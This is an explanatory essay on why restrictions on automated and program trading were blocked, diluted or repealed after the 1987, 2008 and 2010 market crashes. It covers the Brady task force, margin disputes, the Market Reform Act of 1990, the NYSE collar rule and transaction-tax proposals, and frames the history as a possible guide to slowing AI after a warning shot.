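# Why restrictions on automated trading failed after market crashes, and what that suggests about slowing AI

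## Automated trading and the rules proposed for it

Automated trading is buying and selling in which a computer program decides or carries out the orders. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, trace its growth to an increasingly complex financial system, to mathematical models of markets that economists developed from the 1950s onward, and to cheap computing power. After the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2010, governments considered banning, slowing, taxing or licensing it. Most of these measures never took effect, took effect in a weaker form, or did not last. Authorities did adopt and keep rules that pause a falling market or contain a malfunction. The reasons for this difference are disputed. They matter for artificial intelligence because some people expect a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, to lead governments to slow it down.

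### How an order reaches a market

To trade shares, an investor gives an order to a broker, who sends it to an exchange or a dealer. The order may set a limit ("buy 100 shares at $50 or less") or accept the best price available. If another trader is already offering an acceptable price, the trade happens at once. Otherwise, a limit order waits in a queue called the order book until another trader accepts it or the investor cancels it. After a trade, a clearinghouse guarantees that the buyer pays and the seller delivers.

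Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so a market maker stands ready to trade with either. Suppose a market maker bids $49.99 for a share and offers it at $50.01. The two-cent difference is the spread, which the market maker earns on each share it buys and then sells at those prices, and which an investor loses by buying a share and immediately selling it. A market maker can lose money if the price drops while it is holding shares, so market makers tend to widen their spreads or stop trading when prices are moving sharply.

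In 1987, one dealer, called the specialist, made the market in each stock on the New York Stock Exchange and had a duty to keep trading orderly by buying and selling from its own inventory. Today computers match most orders, and fast trading firms do much of the market making, usually without that duty.

A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts without moving the price. A narrow spread between buying and selling prices is a common sign of liquidity, but it applies only to the shares that can be traded at the best prices. Somebody selling a million shares will use up the best bids and have to accept lower ones. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), better known as the Brady Commission, described an "illusion of liquidity" that existed before the 1987 crash. The market had absorbed ordinary selling, and some large investors had adopted strategies that relied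 on it to absorb everyone selling at once.

### Program trading, index arbitrage and portfolio insurance

Program trading, which was blamed for the 1987 crash, means trading a whole basket of stocks at once. The New York Stock Exchange defines it as any trade in fifteen or more stocks worth more than $1 million in total. In the 1970s, according to an Econlib article by the economist Dean Furbush, traders walked these orders around the exchange floor from one specialist's post to the next. By 1987 brokers could send the whole list through the exchange's automated order system. Furbush, who once worked at the SEC and defends program trading, stresses that people still made the decisions and that the machines mostly sped up the paperwork.

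Much of the controversy concerned index arbitrage, one use of program trading. It uses stock-index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the value of an index such as the S&P 500 at a set price on a later date. The future normally costs slightly more than the shares, a gap that reflects interest rates and dividends. When the gap becomes abnormal, an arbitrageur buys whichever is relatively cheap and sells the other.

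The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave an example in round numbers that ignores interest and dividends. The shares in an index stand at 100 and the future at 101. A trader who holds the shares can lock in a profit of 1 by selling the future, because the two prices must meet on the day the contract ends. If both finish at 90, the shares lose 10 and the sale of the future gains 11. If both finish at 110, the shares gain 10 and the sale of the future loses 9. The trader can make more if the future falls below the shares before the contract ends. If the shares fall to 98 and the future to 97, the trader can sell the shares at a loss of 2, buy back the future at a gain of 4, and keep 2. Because these margins are thin, they are worth pursuing only on very large trades.

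People disagree about that last step, in which a fall in the price of the future in Chicago led somebody to sell shares in New York. Furbush thinks this is the market working properly, because arbitrage carries news from one market to the other, much as customers who switch to the shorter line in a restaurant even out the wait. Critics think it also carries panic.

Portfolio insurance is a strategy that sells automatically as prices fall, to limit a fund's losses, and buys again as they rise. A computer model, based on the mathematics of pricing stock options, sets the proportion of the fund to hold in stocks at each level of the market. For example, a fund with $100 million in stocks might move $10 million into cash after a small fall and another $15 million after the next one. No insurance company covers the losses, so the protection depends on finding buyers at every step down. According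 to the task force, most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares, and several had no access to their clients' shares.

The two strategies could reinforce each other. When portfolio insurers sell heavily, the price of the future falls below that of the shares. Arbitrageurs then buy the future and sell the shares, which lowers share prices and leads the insurers, following their models, to sell more. Economists disagree about how much this loop contributed to the 1987 crash.

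### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading (HFT) became prominent two decades later. HFT firms usually trade with their own money, placing and canceling many orders within fractions of a second. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, listed other typical features: very fast computers, servers placed in an exchange's data center to save time, and positions held only briefly, with few or none left at the end of the day. Some of these firms are market makers, while others practice arbitrage or look for short-lived patterns in prices.

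This description is not a legal definition, which American law lacked in 2014, when the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* surveyed the subject for legislators. SEC staff had warned that the signs of HFT visible in public data, such as bursts of cancellations, also appear in other computer-assisted trading. Some opponents of a definition argued that any numerical threshold would be arbitrary. The difficulty of defining HFT is a practical problem because a rule that applies only to high-frequency traders has to identify them.

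Supporters say HFT narrows spreads and so makes trading cheaper for everybody. Critics complain of "phantom liquidity" (orders that vanish when an investor tries to trade against them) and of exchanges selling faster data to those who can pay.

### Three crashes

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it fell 12.8 percent. Over the four trading days ending that Monday, American stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of all shares changed hands.

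The financial crisis of 2008 revived proposals to tax financial trading, which would fall most heavily on the fastest traders, although automated trading did not cause the crisis. Large institutions had built up positions in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, through private deals that they did not have to report. When losses came, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) recounts, nobody could tell who was exposed to them.

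In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly rebounded. According to the SEC, exchanges canceled trades in 286 securities, all made at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before the plunge.

### Restrictions and safeguards

Governments have considered four kinds of rule for automated trading. One is to ban or slow it. A legislature can ban a strategy such as index arbitrage, or a regulator can set a minimum resting time, which requires traders to leave an order open for a period such as 500 milliseconds before they cancel it. That is a long time for a market maker, who must honor the quoted price even if news arrives and everyone else can see that the price is out of date.

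A transaction tax discourages frequent trading by making each trade cost more. A tax of 0.1 percent on each purchase would add 5 cents to the price of a $50 share. A pension fund that buys the share and keeps it for ten years would pay the 5 cents once, but a market maker who hopes to earn a two-cent spread would lose 3 cents every time and have to widen the spread or stop trading.

Licensing requires firms to register, open their books to inspectors and meet certain standards. One bill before Congress in 2013 and 2014 would have made high-frequency traders in derivatives register with their regulator and report to it twice a year.

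The remaining kind of rule pauses trading or limits the damage from errors. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount, so that people have time to find out what is happening and buyers have time to appear. Other rules require a firm's systems to reject orders above a certain size, or to have a switch that cuts off a faulty program. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in August 2012 because of an error in its electronic trading, which shows why a firm might want such a switch.

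A restriction is a rule meant to reduce the amount or speed of automated trading, or to limit who can do it. Examples are bans, minimum resting times for orders and transaction taxes. A safeguard, such as a circuit breaker or an order limit, lets automated trading continue but limits the damage when it goes wrong. Licensing is a restriction if it keeps firms out of the market, and a safeguard if it only requires them to test software and keep records. A rule that shuts out program traders on days of large price swings has a trigger like a circuit breaker's, but it is a restriction because it stops only one kind of trading.

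A restriction can fail in four ways:

- Blocked: it never becomes a rule, because a bill dies in committee, a regulator drops a proposal or a court strikes it down.
- Diluted: it becomes a rule, but in a form too weak or too full of exemptions to change much.
- Unused: the power or the rule exists, and nobody applies it.
- Repealed: it takes effect for a time, and then the authorities remove it.

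The same measure can fail in more than one of these ways, for instance when one legislature weakens a tax and a later one abolishes it. A repealed rule leaves a record of its effects, while a blocked proposal is some evidence of its opponents' strength but not of how it would have worked. A measure counts as failed here even if the legislature was right to reject it.

### Why the United States has two market regulators

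Two agencies are responsible for these rules in the United States. Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 and Senate hearings that exposed fraud in the stock market. Futures grew out of trade in farm products, and from 1936 an office in the Department of Agriculture supervised them. In 1974 Congress gave that role to a new agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), shortly before exchanges expanded into futures on interest rates and stock indexes. Most derivatives trading now has nothing to do with farming, but the House and Senate agriculture committees still oversee the CFTC. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee oversee the SEC. The latter took over from the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2001.

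Stock-index futures could have fallen under either the SEC or the CFTC. The agencies divided responsibility in the Shad-Johnson Accord, which Congress wrote into law in legislation of 1982. As the SEC later described it, the accord left all futures with the CFTC, including those on stock indexes, and gave the SEC a consultative role in approving new index contracts. In index arbitrage, the SEC therefore regulated the stock trades and the CFTC regulated the futures trades. The Federal Reserve set the initial margin requirement for stocks (the collateral that traders must post), while the futures exchanges set their own margin requirements.

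The 1988 task force concluded that stocks, index futures and options were "in fact one market" and wanted a single agency to coordinate the rules that cut across it. Merging the SEC and the CFTC would go further, and at least one set of congressional committees would lose its influence over a wealthy industry. The agencies remain separate, and in 2026 Law360's *SEC, CFTC Seek Input To Align Portfolio Margining Rules* reported that they were jointly asking for advice on how to align some of their margin requirements.

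### How an American agency makes a rule

Five commissioners lead each agency. The president appoints them to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. For most of the period since 1987, officials and courts treated such commissions as independent, meaning a president could not dismiss a member merely over policy. But in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in a case about the Federal Trade Commission that presidents may remove members of independent agencies at will, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. In November 2026, President Trump sent the Senate four nominees for vacant seats at the SEC and CFTC, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Sends Bipartisan Slate of Nominees to Senate for SEC, CFTC* (2026).

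The agency's staff write the first draft of a rule. Crawford, Karpoff and colleagues note in *Memorandum Concerning the Securities and Exchange Commission* that the staff can shape a rule a great deal at this stage, but that only a majority of the commissioners can propose or adopt one. If the majority votes to propose, the agency publishes the text and invites public comment, usually for a month or more. Trading firms, exchanges and investors' groups submit arguments and data. The staff then revise the draft, respond to the main objections and assess the costs and benefits, and the commissioners vote again. A firm or trade association that dislikes the result can sue, and a federal court may strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its legal powers or failed to justify its decision.

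The process can take years. The commission's membership may change between the two votes, and the chair, who controls the agency's priorities, may never call the second. Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist, and Lo describe a slow process, open to intense lobbying and legal challenge, in an industry that changes quickly.

Exchanges can also propose restrictions, because they write and enforce the rules for trading on their own premises and systems. An exchange can draft a rule to halt trading after a steep fall or to limit what program traders may do on its systems, but federal regulators must approve any change to its rules.

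## What was proposed after 1987 and what became of it

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by Nicholas Brady, had 60 days to study the crash and reported to President Reagan in January 1988. It recommended that one agency coordinate the rules affecting stocks, futures and options together, and that a single system clear all three. It also wanted consistent margins, circuit breakers that worked across the markets, and information systems that would show regulators who was trading in each.

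The task force did not propose banning program trading. Its members traced much of the damage to heavy selling by a few institutions, but they called trading across markets "an important innovation" and said their plan mostly reassigned existing duties. The closest they came to restricting program traders directly was to suggest studying whether the New York Stock Exchange should put the public's orders ahead of institutions' orders in its automated system when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

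### The single agency

The coordinating agency would have handled only the matters that cut across markets, leaving the rest to the SEC and the CFTC. The task force thought the Federal Reserve "well qualified" for the job but did not firmly recommend it. The Fed already set margins on stocks, understood the banking system, and had supplied the cash that steadied the markets in October 1987. But traders might take more risks if they expected the Fed to rescue them, and an agency that independent might respond slowly to innovation.

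The task force also considered a joint committee of the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, but warned that such a committee could diffuse responsibility and be too cumbersome to act quickly in a crisis.

Reagan chose a committee anyway, and on March 18, 1988, his spokesman announced a Working Group on Financial Markets (Fitzwater, *Statement by Marlin Fitzwater*, 1988). The group had 60 days to report and was instructed to look for private-sector solutions where possible. The Treasury chaired it, and the other members were Alan Greenspan of the Fed, David Ruder of the SEC and Wendy Gramm of the CFTC. In a statement the same day, the White House told the members to keep in mind the "international competitiveness" of American markets (Reagan Library, 1988).

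The SEC wanted more than a committee. *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (Ruder, 1988), given the day before the announcement, called for mandatory coordination of all regulation of stocks and the products based on them, "if not by one agency". Gramm (1988) wrote to the Senate Banking Committee that her agency, the CFTC, needed no new legal powers. It could already order an exchange to halt trading or raise margins in an emergency, and it had used its emergency powers only four times.

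The Working Group reported in May without proposing a single agency. In June, Gramm (1988) told the House Agriculture Committee in *Testimony of Dr. Wendy L. Gramm* that voluntary cooperation would work better than a structure set by law, and that a reorganization would distract from more urgent repairs. George Gould, the Treasury official on the Working Group, testified before the same committee that day. In *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould*, Gould (1988) denied that the group was a "stalling device" and said it had found ways to act immediately, while legislation might take years of argument.

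The committee they were addressing had a stake in the outcome, since it oversaw the CFTC, and financial contracts made up 61 percent of futures trading by 1990. The Chicago exchanges, which handled most of that trading and set their own margins, also opposed putting another regulator above the CFTC. The task force had warned that exchanges "may not be pleased" with its plan.

The dispute revived after stocks fell sharply again in October 1989. Brady was by then Treasury Secretary, and in 1990 the administration asked Congress to move stock-index futures to the SEC. In testimony that May, Gramm (1990) argued that futures needed their own regulator because every contract has a buyer who gains when the price rises and a seller who gains when it falls. A rule that slows only falling prices therefore favors the buyer. The SEC had such a rule for short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope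 of buying them back for less), but the CFTC did not. Congress left index futures with the CFTC.

### Margins

The task force wanted margins, or collateral, on futures to be close to the 20 to 25 percent that professionals posted on stocks. Lower margins let a trader take a larger position with the same money. In the task force's example from the day of the crash, a professional classed as a hedger, meaning someone using futures to offset a risk held elsewhere, could put up $7,500, or about 6 percent, to control $130,000 worth of stock through one S&P 500 future. Buying the shares directly would have required about $35,000. Index arbitrage could carry the effect of the full $130,000 futures position into the stock market.

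Ruder asked the futures exchanges for a temporary increase to about that level, with an exemption for traders on the exchange floor, who had done little of the selling in October. By then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which traded the S&P 500 future, required margin of $18,000 from speculators and $10,000 from hedgers on a contract worth about $135,000. A 20 percent margin would have been $27,000. Ruder conceded that nobody knew how much low margins had contributed to the crash, but he thought the doubt justified a temporary increase while the agencies studied the question.

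Gramm replied that the comparison with stocks was misleading. Futures traders had to cover their losses in cash every day, while a buyer of stocks had five business days to make the first payment. Large speculators held less than 5 percent of outstanding S&P 500 contracts in mid-October 1987. Most of the rest belonged to institutions, which generally held stocks or other positions that offset their futures. Gramm also expected higher margins to drive trading abroad. Stocks would probably stay in their home market, but a contract settled in cash could easily move, and the customers might never come back.

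The Working Group accepted much of this argument by redefining "consistent." The task force had wanted a dollar of collateral to support about the same amount of stock in either market. The Working Group instead asked how much collateral would protect a broker against a customer's default. Gramm explained that it calculated the margin that would have covered 99 percent of price changes from January 1986 to April 1988. Slightly more than 5 percent was enough for an index future, because an index moves less than most individual stocks and traders settled their losses within a day. A typical stock, with five days to collect the money, needed slightly more than 17 percent. On this test, stock margins should be about three and a half times as high as futures margins, and existing futures margins were adequate.

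A test that sets aside the worst 1 percent of price changes leaves out crashes like the one on October 19. Gramm answered that capital requirements, guarantee funds and extra calls for cash during the day existed for such extremes, and that no customer had lost money in October through the default of a futures clearinghouse member. The Working Group concluded that covering every possible fall would make trading too expensive.

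The Working Group's members still disagreed about whether to raise margins further to calm the market and whether federal regulators should oversee the exchanges' decisions. Johnson (1988), in *The Position of the Working Group Members on Margin Authority*, set out their positions for a congressional committee.

| Member | Raise futures margins to reduce volatility? | Federal oversight of margins? |
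|---|---|---|
| Ruder (SEC) | Yes | Yes, with the Fed settling disputes between the SEC and the CFTC |
| Greenspan (Fed) | No | Yes, through a veto for each exchange's own regulator |
| Gould (Treasury) | No | Yes, through the same veto |
| Gramm (CFTC) | No | No, beyond the CFTC's emergency powers |

Greenspan, whose agency the task force had favored as coordinator, saw no justification for another layer of oversight above the existing regulators. Ruder (1988), in *Statement to the President by Chairman Ruder*, stressed to Reagan that three of the four members supported some federal role. However, Ruder was the only member who supported raising margins.

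The exchanges raised futures margins, but by less than Ruder wanted. According to Johnson, the margin for an institution using the S&P 500 future was 4 percent just before the crash and 7 percent in May 1988. In 1992, Congress gave the Fed authority over margins on stock-index futures. The Fed then delegated that authority to the CFTC, whose chair had argued in 1988 that such oversight was unnecessary.

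### Circuit breakers and clearing

Circuit breakers met much less resistance, although the SEC at first opposed automatic ones. In March 1988 Ruder warned that traders might rush to sell as the market neared a fixed limit, and he preferred to let officials decide based on conditions at the time. The task force answered objections like this by pointing out that trading had halted in October 1987 anyway. Order systems had jammed, telephones had gone unanswered, and exchanges had stopped trading in individual stocks without a common plan. The task force thought halts agreed in advance would be safer.

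By May Ruder had changed his mind, and the Working Group's members unanimously recommended a plan. Trading would stop in all American stock, options and index futures markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. With the Dow near 2,000, these were falls of roughly 12 and 20 percent, so the halts would be rare. The exchanges adopted the plan through their own rules later that year, without legislation. They later replaced the point thresholds with percentages.

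The agreement reflected a distinction Gould drew for the House Agriculture Committee. The Treasury worried about a chain of unpaid debts, in which traders stop dealing because they doubt that others can pay, but it did not regard daily price swings as a threat of that kind. Those swings were also subsiding. The standard deviation of the S&P 500's daily changes, a measure of their typical size, was about 3.5 percentage points from October 1987 to January 1988. It fell to 1.1 from February to April 1988, compared with an average of 0.8 from 1983 to 1986.

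A single clearing system would have addressed the danger that worried Gould, but it won less support. In October 1987 separate clearinghouses handled stocks, options and futures, and none could see all of a firm's positions. A firm could be owed money by one clearinghouse while having to find cash for another. The task force thought this arrangement, more than any real insolvency, had brought the financial system "to the brink" on October 20. Gramm saw an advantage in separation, because a failure in one clearinghouse might not spread to the others, and competition kept costs down. The Working Group recommended better links between the clearinghouses and trials of cross-margining, which lets a trader's holdings in one market count toward the collateral due in another.

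### The Market Reform Act of 1990

Congress acted on parts of the agenda after the market fell again. On Friday, October 13, 1989, the Dow dropped about 190 points, or nearly 7 percent. SEC staff studied that day and the following Monday and found that index arbitrage and other program selling "significantly accelerated and exacerbated" the decline, as quoted in WatersTechnology's *CORE DUMP*. A year later, George H. W. Bush signed the *Market Reform Act of 1990*.

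The act came from the committees that oversaw the SEC, and it amended securities law but not futures law. Section 5 directed the SEC to work with the CFTC to help establish "linked or coordinated facilities" for clearing, a weaker aim than the single system the task force had wanted. Instead of creating a single agency, section 8 required the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC to report to Congress every year until 1995 on how well they were coordinating and whether margins were adequate.

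Section 2 strengthened the SEC's emergency powers. The act defined an emergency to include sudden and excessive price swings that threaten orderly markets. The SEC could suspend or change trading rules for up to ten business days without the usual notice and comment. It could also close the whole stock market for up to 90 days if the president did not object. In September 2008, the SEC used its emergency powers to temporarily ban short sales of financial companies' shares.

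Section 6 was a greater threat to program traders. It allowed the SEC to "prohibit or constrain" a trading practice during periods of extraordinary volatility, but only if the SEC found that the practice had already contributed significantly to extraordinary volatility that threatened fair and orderly markets, and was "reasonably certain" to produce such volatility again unless stopped or limited. Even then, the SEC had to minimize the effect on normal trading and on individuals' freedom to buy and sell.

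The staff study of October 1989 might have supported a finding about the past. It would have been much harder to show that index arbitrage was reasonably certain to do the same again, because economists could not agree on what it had done in 1987. Congress also let affected parties challenge these rules directly in a federal appeals court, so a trading firm could have asked judges to examine both findings. Section 6 was the strongest authority over program trading that Congress granted after the crash, but the SEC does not appear ever to have used it to restrain a trading practice.

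The task force's recommendation on information became section 3. In 1987 the futures markets had records of large traders and their positions, but the stock exchanges' records named only the brokers, so investigators had to reconstruct afterward which pension funds or insurers had sold. Under section 3, large traders would identify themselves and their accounts to the SEC and to their brokers. The brokers would keep records of those traders' transactions and have them ready for the SEC by the next morning.

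None of this could start until the SEC wrote a rule setting the size at which a trader counted as large. The act required it to consider the cost, existing reporting systems and the position of American markets relative to foreign ones. The SEC drafted rules in the 1990s but adopted none until Rule 13h-1 in July 2011, more than twenty years after the act and a year after the Flash Crash. Few people had objected in principle to the government knowing who traded, so the delay shows that a safeguard can also take a long time to start when a statute sets no deadline.

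### Rule 80A

The New York Stock Exchange imposed the longest-lasting American restriction on program trading. The first version of its Rule 80A, which the SEC approved in April 1988, barred firms from sending index-arbitrage orders through the exchange's automated system once the Dow had moved 50 points up or down from the previous close. Webb (1988), in a comment letter to the SEC, noted exceptions, including one for orders sent before the Dow reached the trigger.

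This version was easy to get around. Firms could hand the orders to brokers on the exchange floor. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that this would delay a trade by only a few minutes (*NYSE Expected to Phase Out Its Rule to Curb Program Trading*). There was also reason to doubt that blocking arbitrage would help. On October 19 the automated system had become too clogged for arbitrageurs to use. The task force concluded that without their buying, futures had fallen further below the price of the stocks, and that this gap had put more pressure on stock prices.

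In May 1988 five large Wall Street firms said they would voluntarily stop index arbitrage for their own accounts because customers were worried about volatility. The next day the CFTC unanimously approved the first new stock-index futures since the crash, the Los Angeles Times reported in *CFTC Votes to Allow 2 New Index Futures*.

Later in 1988 the exchange replaced the first restriction with a "sidecar". If the main S&P 500 future fell 12 points, the exchange's computers set program-trading orders aside for five minutes, matched buyers with sellers, and reported any imbalance to the specialists. The sidecar covered all program trading in the index's stocks, but it delayed orders instead of refusing them.

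The 1989 fall led to a tougher rule. In February 1990, the exchange proposed that on volatile days arbitrageurs should trade only in ways that steadied prices. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* described the proposal as a response to public outrage. Most of the comment letters asked the SEC to reject the plan, but the SEC let it proceed. *Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1998) reports that the curb began as a one-year trial in July 1990 and became permanent in 1991.

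Traders called the new restriction the collar. When the Dow was down 50 points from the previous close, an index arbitrageur could no longer sell a stock in the S&P 500 at a falling price. If the stock had just dropped from $50.125 to $50, for example, the arbitrageur had to wait for a buyer willing to pay at least $50.125. If it had just risen to $50, the arbitrageur could sell at $50. When the Dow was up 50 points, arbitrageurs could not buy at a rising price. The collar stopped applying once the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous close.

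Because the trigger was a fixed number of points, the collar tightened as the market rose. At the end of 1990, 50 points was 1.9 percent of the Dow. By 1998 it was 0.6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NYSE Looks to Loosen Dow Trading 'Collar'*. The collar was meant for exceptional days, but the exchange imposed it 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998. The 1998 count exceeds the number of trading days because the collar could be lifted and reimposed within a session.

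In May 1998 the Working Group, a body of federal regulators created after the 1987 crash, wrote to the exchange's chairman that the rule was outdated and the trigger should be much higher. The exchange proposed raising the threshold to 2 percent and removing the collar at 1 percent. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) estimated that the new threshold would have triggered the collar 42 times in 1998, instead of 366. The exchange also dropped the sidecar. Few firms had entered program orders while it was in force, and SEC staff had found that it made no discernible difference during a steep fall in October 1997.

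The SEC received only three comment letters this time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange welcomed the change and called complete abolition "a worthy objective". Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Smith Barney jointly asked the SEC to press for repeal, and complained that a revised definition of index arbitrage might cover other trades. The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that looser limits would increase arbitrage and volatility and harm small investors. The SEC acknowledged that concern but sided with the rule's critics. It doubted that it made sense to single out index arbitrage, which keeps prices in the two markets aligned, and urged the exchange to keep reviewing whether it needed the rule. Given these doubts, the SEC was unlikely to make the findings that section 6 required.

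With the higher trigger, the exchange imposed the collar only once in 2004 and 2005 combined. Volatility then returned, and by late October 2007 the exchange had imposed it 15 times that year. These counts show how often prices crossed the threshold, so they are not evidence that the collar calmed prices.

The exchange filed to repeal the collar on October 25, 2007. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) gives the exchange's reasons. The exchange had concluded that the collar did not affect volatility, and that markets were as likely to turn around without it. The rule also covered only one strategy, while the number of others had grown greatly in twenty years. And the SEC had ended its own price restrictions on short selling a few months earlier, after almost 70 years.

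The exchange's filing included no measurements to support its view of volatility, although economists had by then studied the collar's effects. Its point about other strategies could equally have supported a broader rule, but the exchange did not have to settle that question before the repeal. It had not asked for comments before filing, and the SEC waived the usual 30-day wait, so the repeal took effect at once. The SEC invited comments afterward and kept the right to cancel the change within 60 days. The exchange kept the rule's definitions of program trading and index arbitrage because its members still had to report those trades.

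## Transaction taxes from 1987 to 2026

A transaction tax would apply to every kind of trading every day, whereas the New York Stock Exchange's collar restricted one strategy on one exchange. The tax would also raise money, which made it attractive to politicians with no particular interest in computerized trading. Members of Congress have proposed such taxes since 1987, but none has passed. The European Commission proposed a common European tax in 2011 and gave up on it in 2025. France and Italy adopted their own taxes, each with a separate levy on high-frequency orders.

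### The case for taxing trades

The idea of taxing trades is older than trading by computer. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* that "a substantial Government transfer tax on all transactions" might be the most useful reform available to the United States. He wanted speculation (guessing how the market will move) to matter less relative to enterprise (judging what a business will earn over many years). In London, brokers' charges and a heavy tax already ruled out much of the trading common in New York.

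Keynes argued that if buying an investment were permanent, like marriage, investors would have to think about its long-term prospects. But he also saw the main objection, which is that people will risk their savings on a company partly because they believe they can sell the shares whenever they like. If they could not, many would hoard or lend the money instead, and new investment would suffer.

The economist James Tobin proposed a tax on exchanging currencies in 1972, but by his own account the idea "fell like a stone in a deep well". He tried again in a 1978 address, reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), which called for throwing "some sand in the wheels" of the currency markets. With a 1 percent tax, moving money into another currency and back would cost 2 percent. To break even, an investor who moved money abroad for three months would need an annual interest rate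 8 percentage points higher than at home, while one who kept it there for a year would need only 2 points more. Tobin expected people to find ways around the tax, but he thought evasion would also cost them money, so the tax would still discourage short-term currency trades.

This arithmetic also applies to shares, but it does not show that the trades a tax discourages are harmful. A small tax also may not stop a speculator who expects a large gain. Davidson (1997) argued in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient* that a Tobin tax at the rates usually proposed would barely deter currency speculation and would probably deter real trade and arbitrage more.

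Two articles published in 1989 argued for taxing share trades. In one, Joseph Stiglitz distinguished the private value of information from its social value. A trader who learns news a day before the newspapers print it can make a fortune, but the gain comes from whoever sold the shares too cheaply. The economy gains little from having prices reflect the news a day sooner, so the money spent on getting it first is largely wasted. Stiglitz wrote before high-frequency trading existed, but his argument fits firms that spend heavily to save fractions of a second.

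In *When Financial Markets Work Too Well*, Summers and Summers (1989) expected a tax on share trading to curb speculation, keep talent and money from flowing into finance, and encourage company managers to plan further ahead. They thought these benefits would probably outweigh the costs of a less liquid market, and pointed to Japan and Britain as countries that taxed trades without crippling their markets. They estimated that a 0.5 percent tax would raise at least $10 billion a year. Lawrence Summers later became Treasury Secretary.

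Opponents of transaction taxes argue that short-term traders correct prices. *The Securities Transactions Tax* (Kiefer, 1990), a report for Congress, gives the example of an investor who thinks a $35 share is worth $36. If buying and reselling it costs less than $1, the investor buys, which helps push the price toward $36. If it costs more, the price stays wrong. Large institutions were then arbitraging gaps of as little as 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and a 0.5 percent tax would have made those trades unprofitable. A tax could also help some speculators. In the model in *Should Speculators be Taxed?* (Dow and Rahi, 2000), a tax makes prices reveal less of what informed traders know, and those traders can gain more from this than they pay in tax.

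Supporters also expected the tax to reduce volatility by driving out badly informed traders whose trades destabilize prices. Opponents expected prices to move in larger jumps because arbitrageurs would wait for larger price gaps before trading. Kiefer doubted both predictions. After regulators freed brokers' commissions in 1975, the average commission that institutions paid fell from 27.5 cents a share to 6.5 cents, but stock market volatility showed no trend up or down.

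### What a small tax costs different traders

Suppose a government taxes every purchase of shares at 0.1 percent. A fund with $100 million in shares that replaces its whole portfolio once a year pays $100,000 in tax each year. If the shares return 7 percent before the tax, the fund's investors keep 6.9 percent.

A high-frequency firm might buy 10 million shares a day at $50 each, resell them within seconds, and earn a fifth of a cent per share, or $20,000 a day. At 5 cents per $50 share, the tax would be $500,000 a day, or 25 times what the firm earns. The firm would break even only if the rate were 0.004 percent. Legislatures are likely to consider only higher rates, which would force the firm to stop trading or to trade only when it could earn far more per share.

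A transaction tax reduces annual returns more when investments are held for less time. Kiefer calculated the real return an investment would need before a 0.5 percent tax on its sale to leave the investor with a real return of 4 percent a year. He assumed inflation of 4 percent. An investment held for three years would need a real return of 4.2 percent a year, one held for a month 10.4 percent, and one held for a week 32.3 percent. In the one-month case, $1,000 has to grow to $1,011.62. The tax takes $5.06 of that, and the remaining gain just covers inflation and the investor's 4 percent.

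A government may want a transaction tax to raise money or to reduce trading, but the goals conflict because firms that trade less pay less tax. Burman, Gale and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* that a broad American tax could raise at most about $75 billion in 2017, at a basic rate of 0.34 percent. Higher rates would raise less because the fall in trading would outweigh the extra tax on each trade.

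The two aims also suggest different exemptions. Governments worried about liquidity often exempt market makers, who would otherwise widen their spreads and make the fund in the example pay more than its $100,000. But many market makers are high-frequency firms, so the exemption can spare the traders the tax was meant to slow.

### American proposals

The United States taxed share transfers from 1914 to 1966. The first rate was 0.02 percent of a share's face value, which was usually below its market price. As Burman and colleagues point out, the tax did not prevent the speculation before the 1929 crash, although it may have been too small to do so. In the 1960s the rate was 0.04 percent.

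The idea returned in 1987 because of the budget deficit. In March, seven months before the crash, House Speaker Jim Wright said the House budget was virtually certain to include some new taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1987). Wright proposed a tax on securities transactions that year. By August, an investor, Lynn Hodson (1987), had complained to an Oklahoma congressman about a tax "when you buy, and again when you sell" that would also fall on pension and mutual funds. Hodson called it unfair to middle-class people who had not caused the deficit. Congress did not adopt the tax before or after the crash.

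The next attempt came from a Republican administration. In the summer of 1990, Treasury Secretary Brady and budget director Richard Darman considered a 0.5 percent tax on sales of stocks, bonds, futures and other financial contracts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a tax of this kind, exempting Treasury securities, would raise about $12 billion a year at first.

The proposed rate was high compared with the cost of trading at the time. Large institutions paid brokers perhaps 0.135 percent on each trade, or 0.27 percent to buy a share and later sell it, and the tax would have nearly tripled that total. Kiefer estimated that trading volume would fall by 7.9 percent. Kiefer also expected share prices to fall by 7.7 percent, because buyers would offer less to allow for the tax that later owners would pay. With the Dow at about 2,900, that was a drop of more than 220 points. Kiefer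 expected prices to recover over time, but politicians might not have wanted to be responsible for the drop less than three years after the crash.

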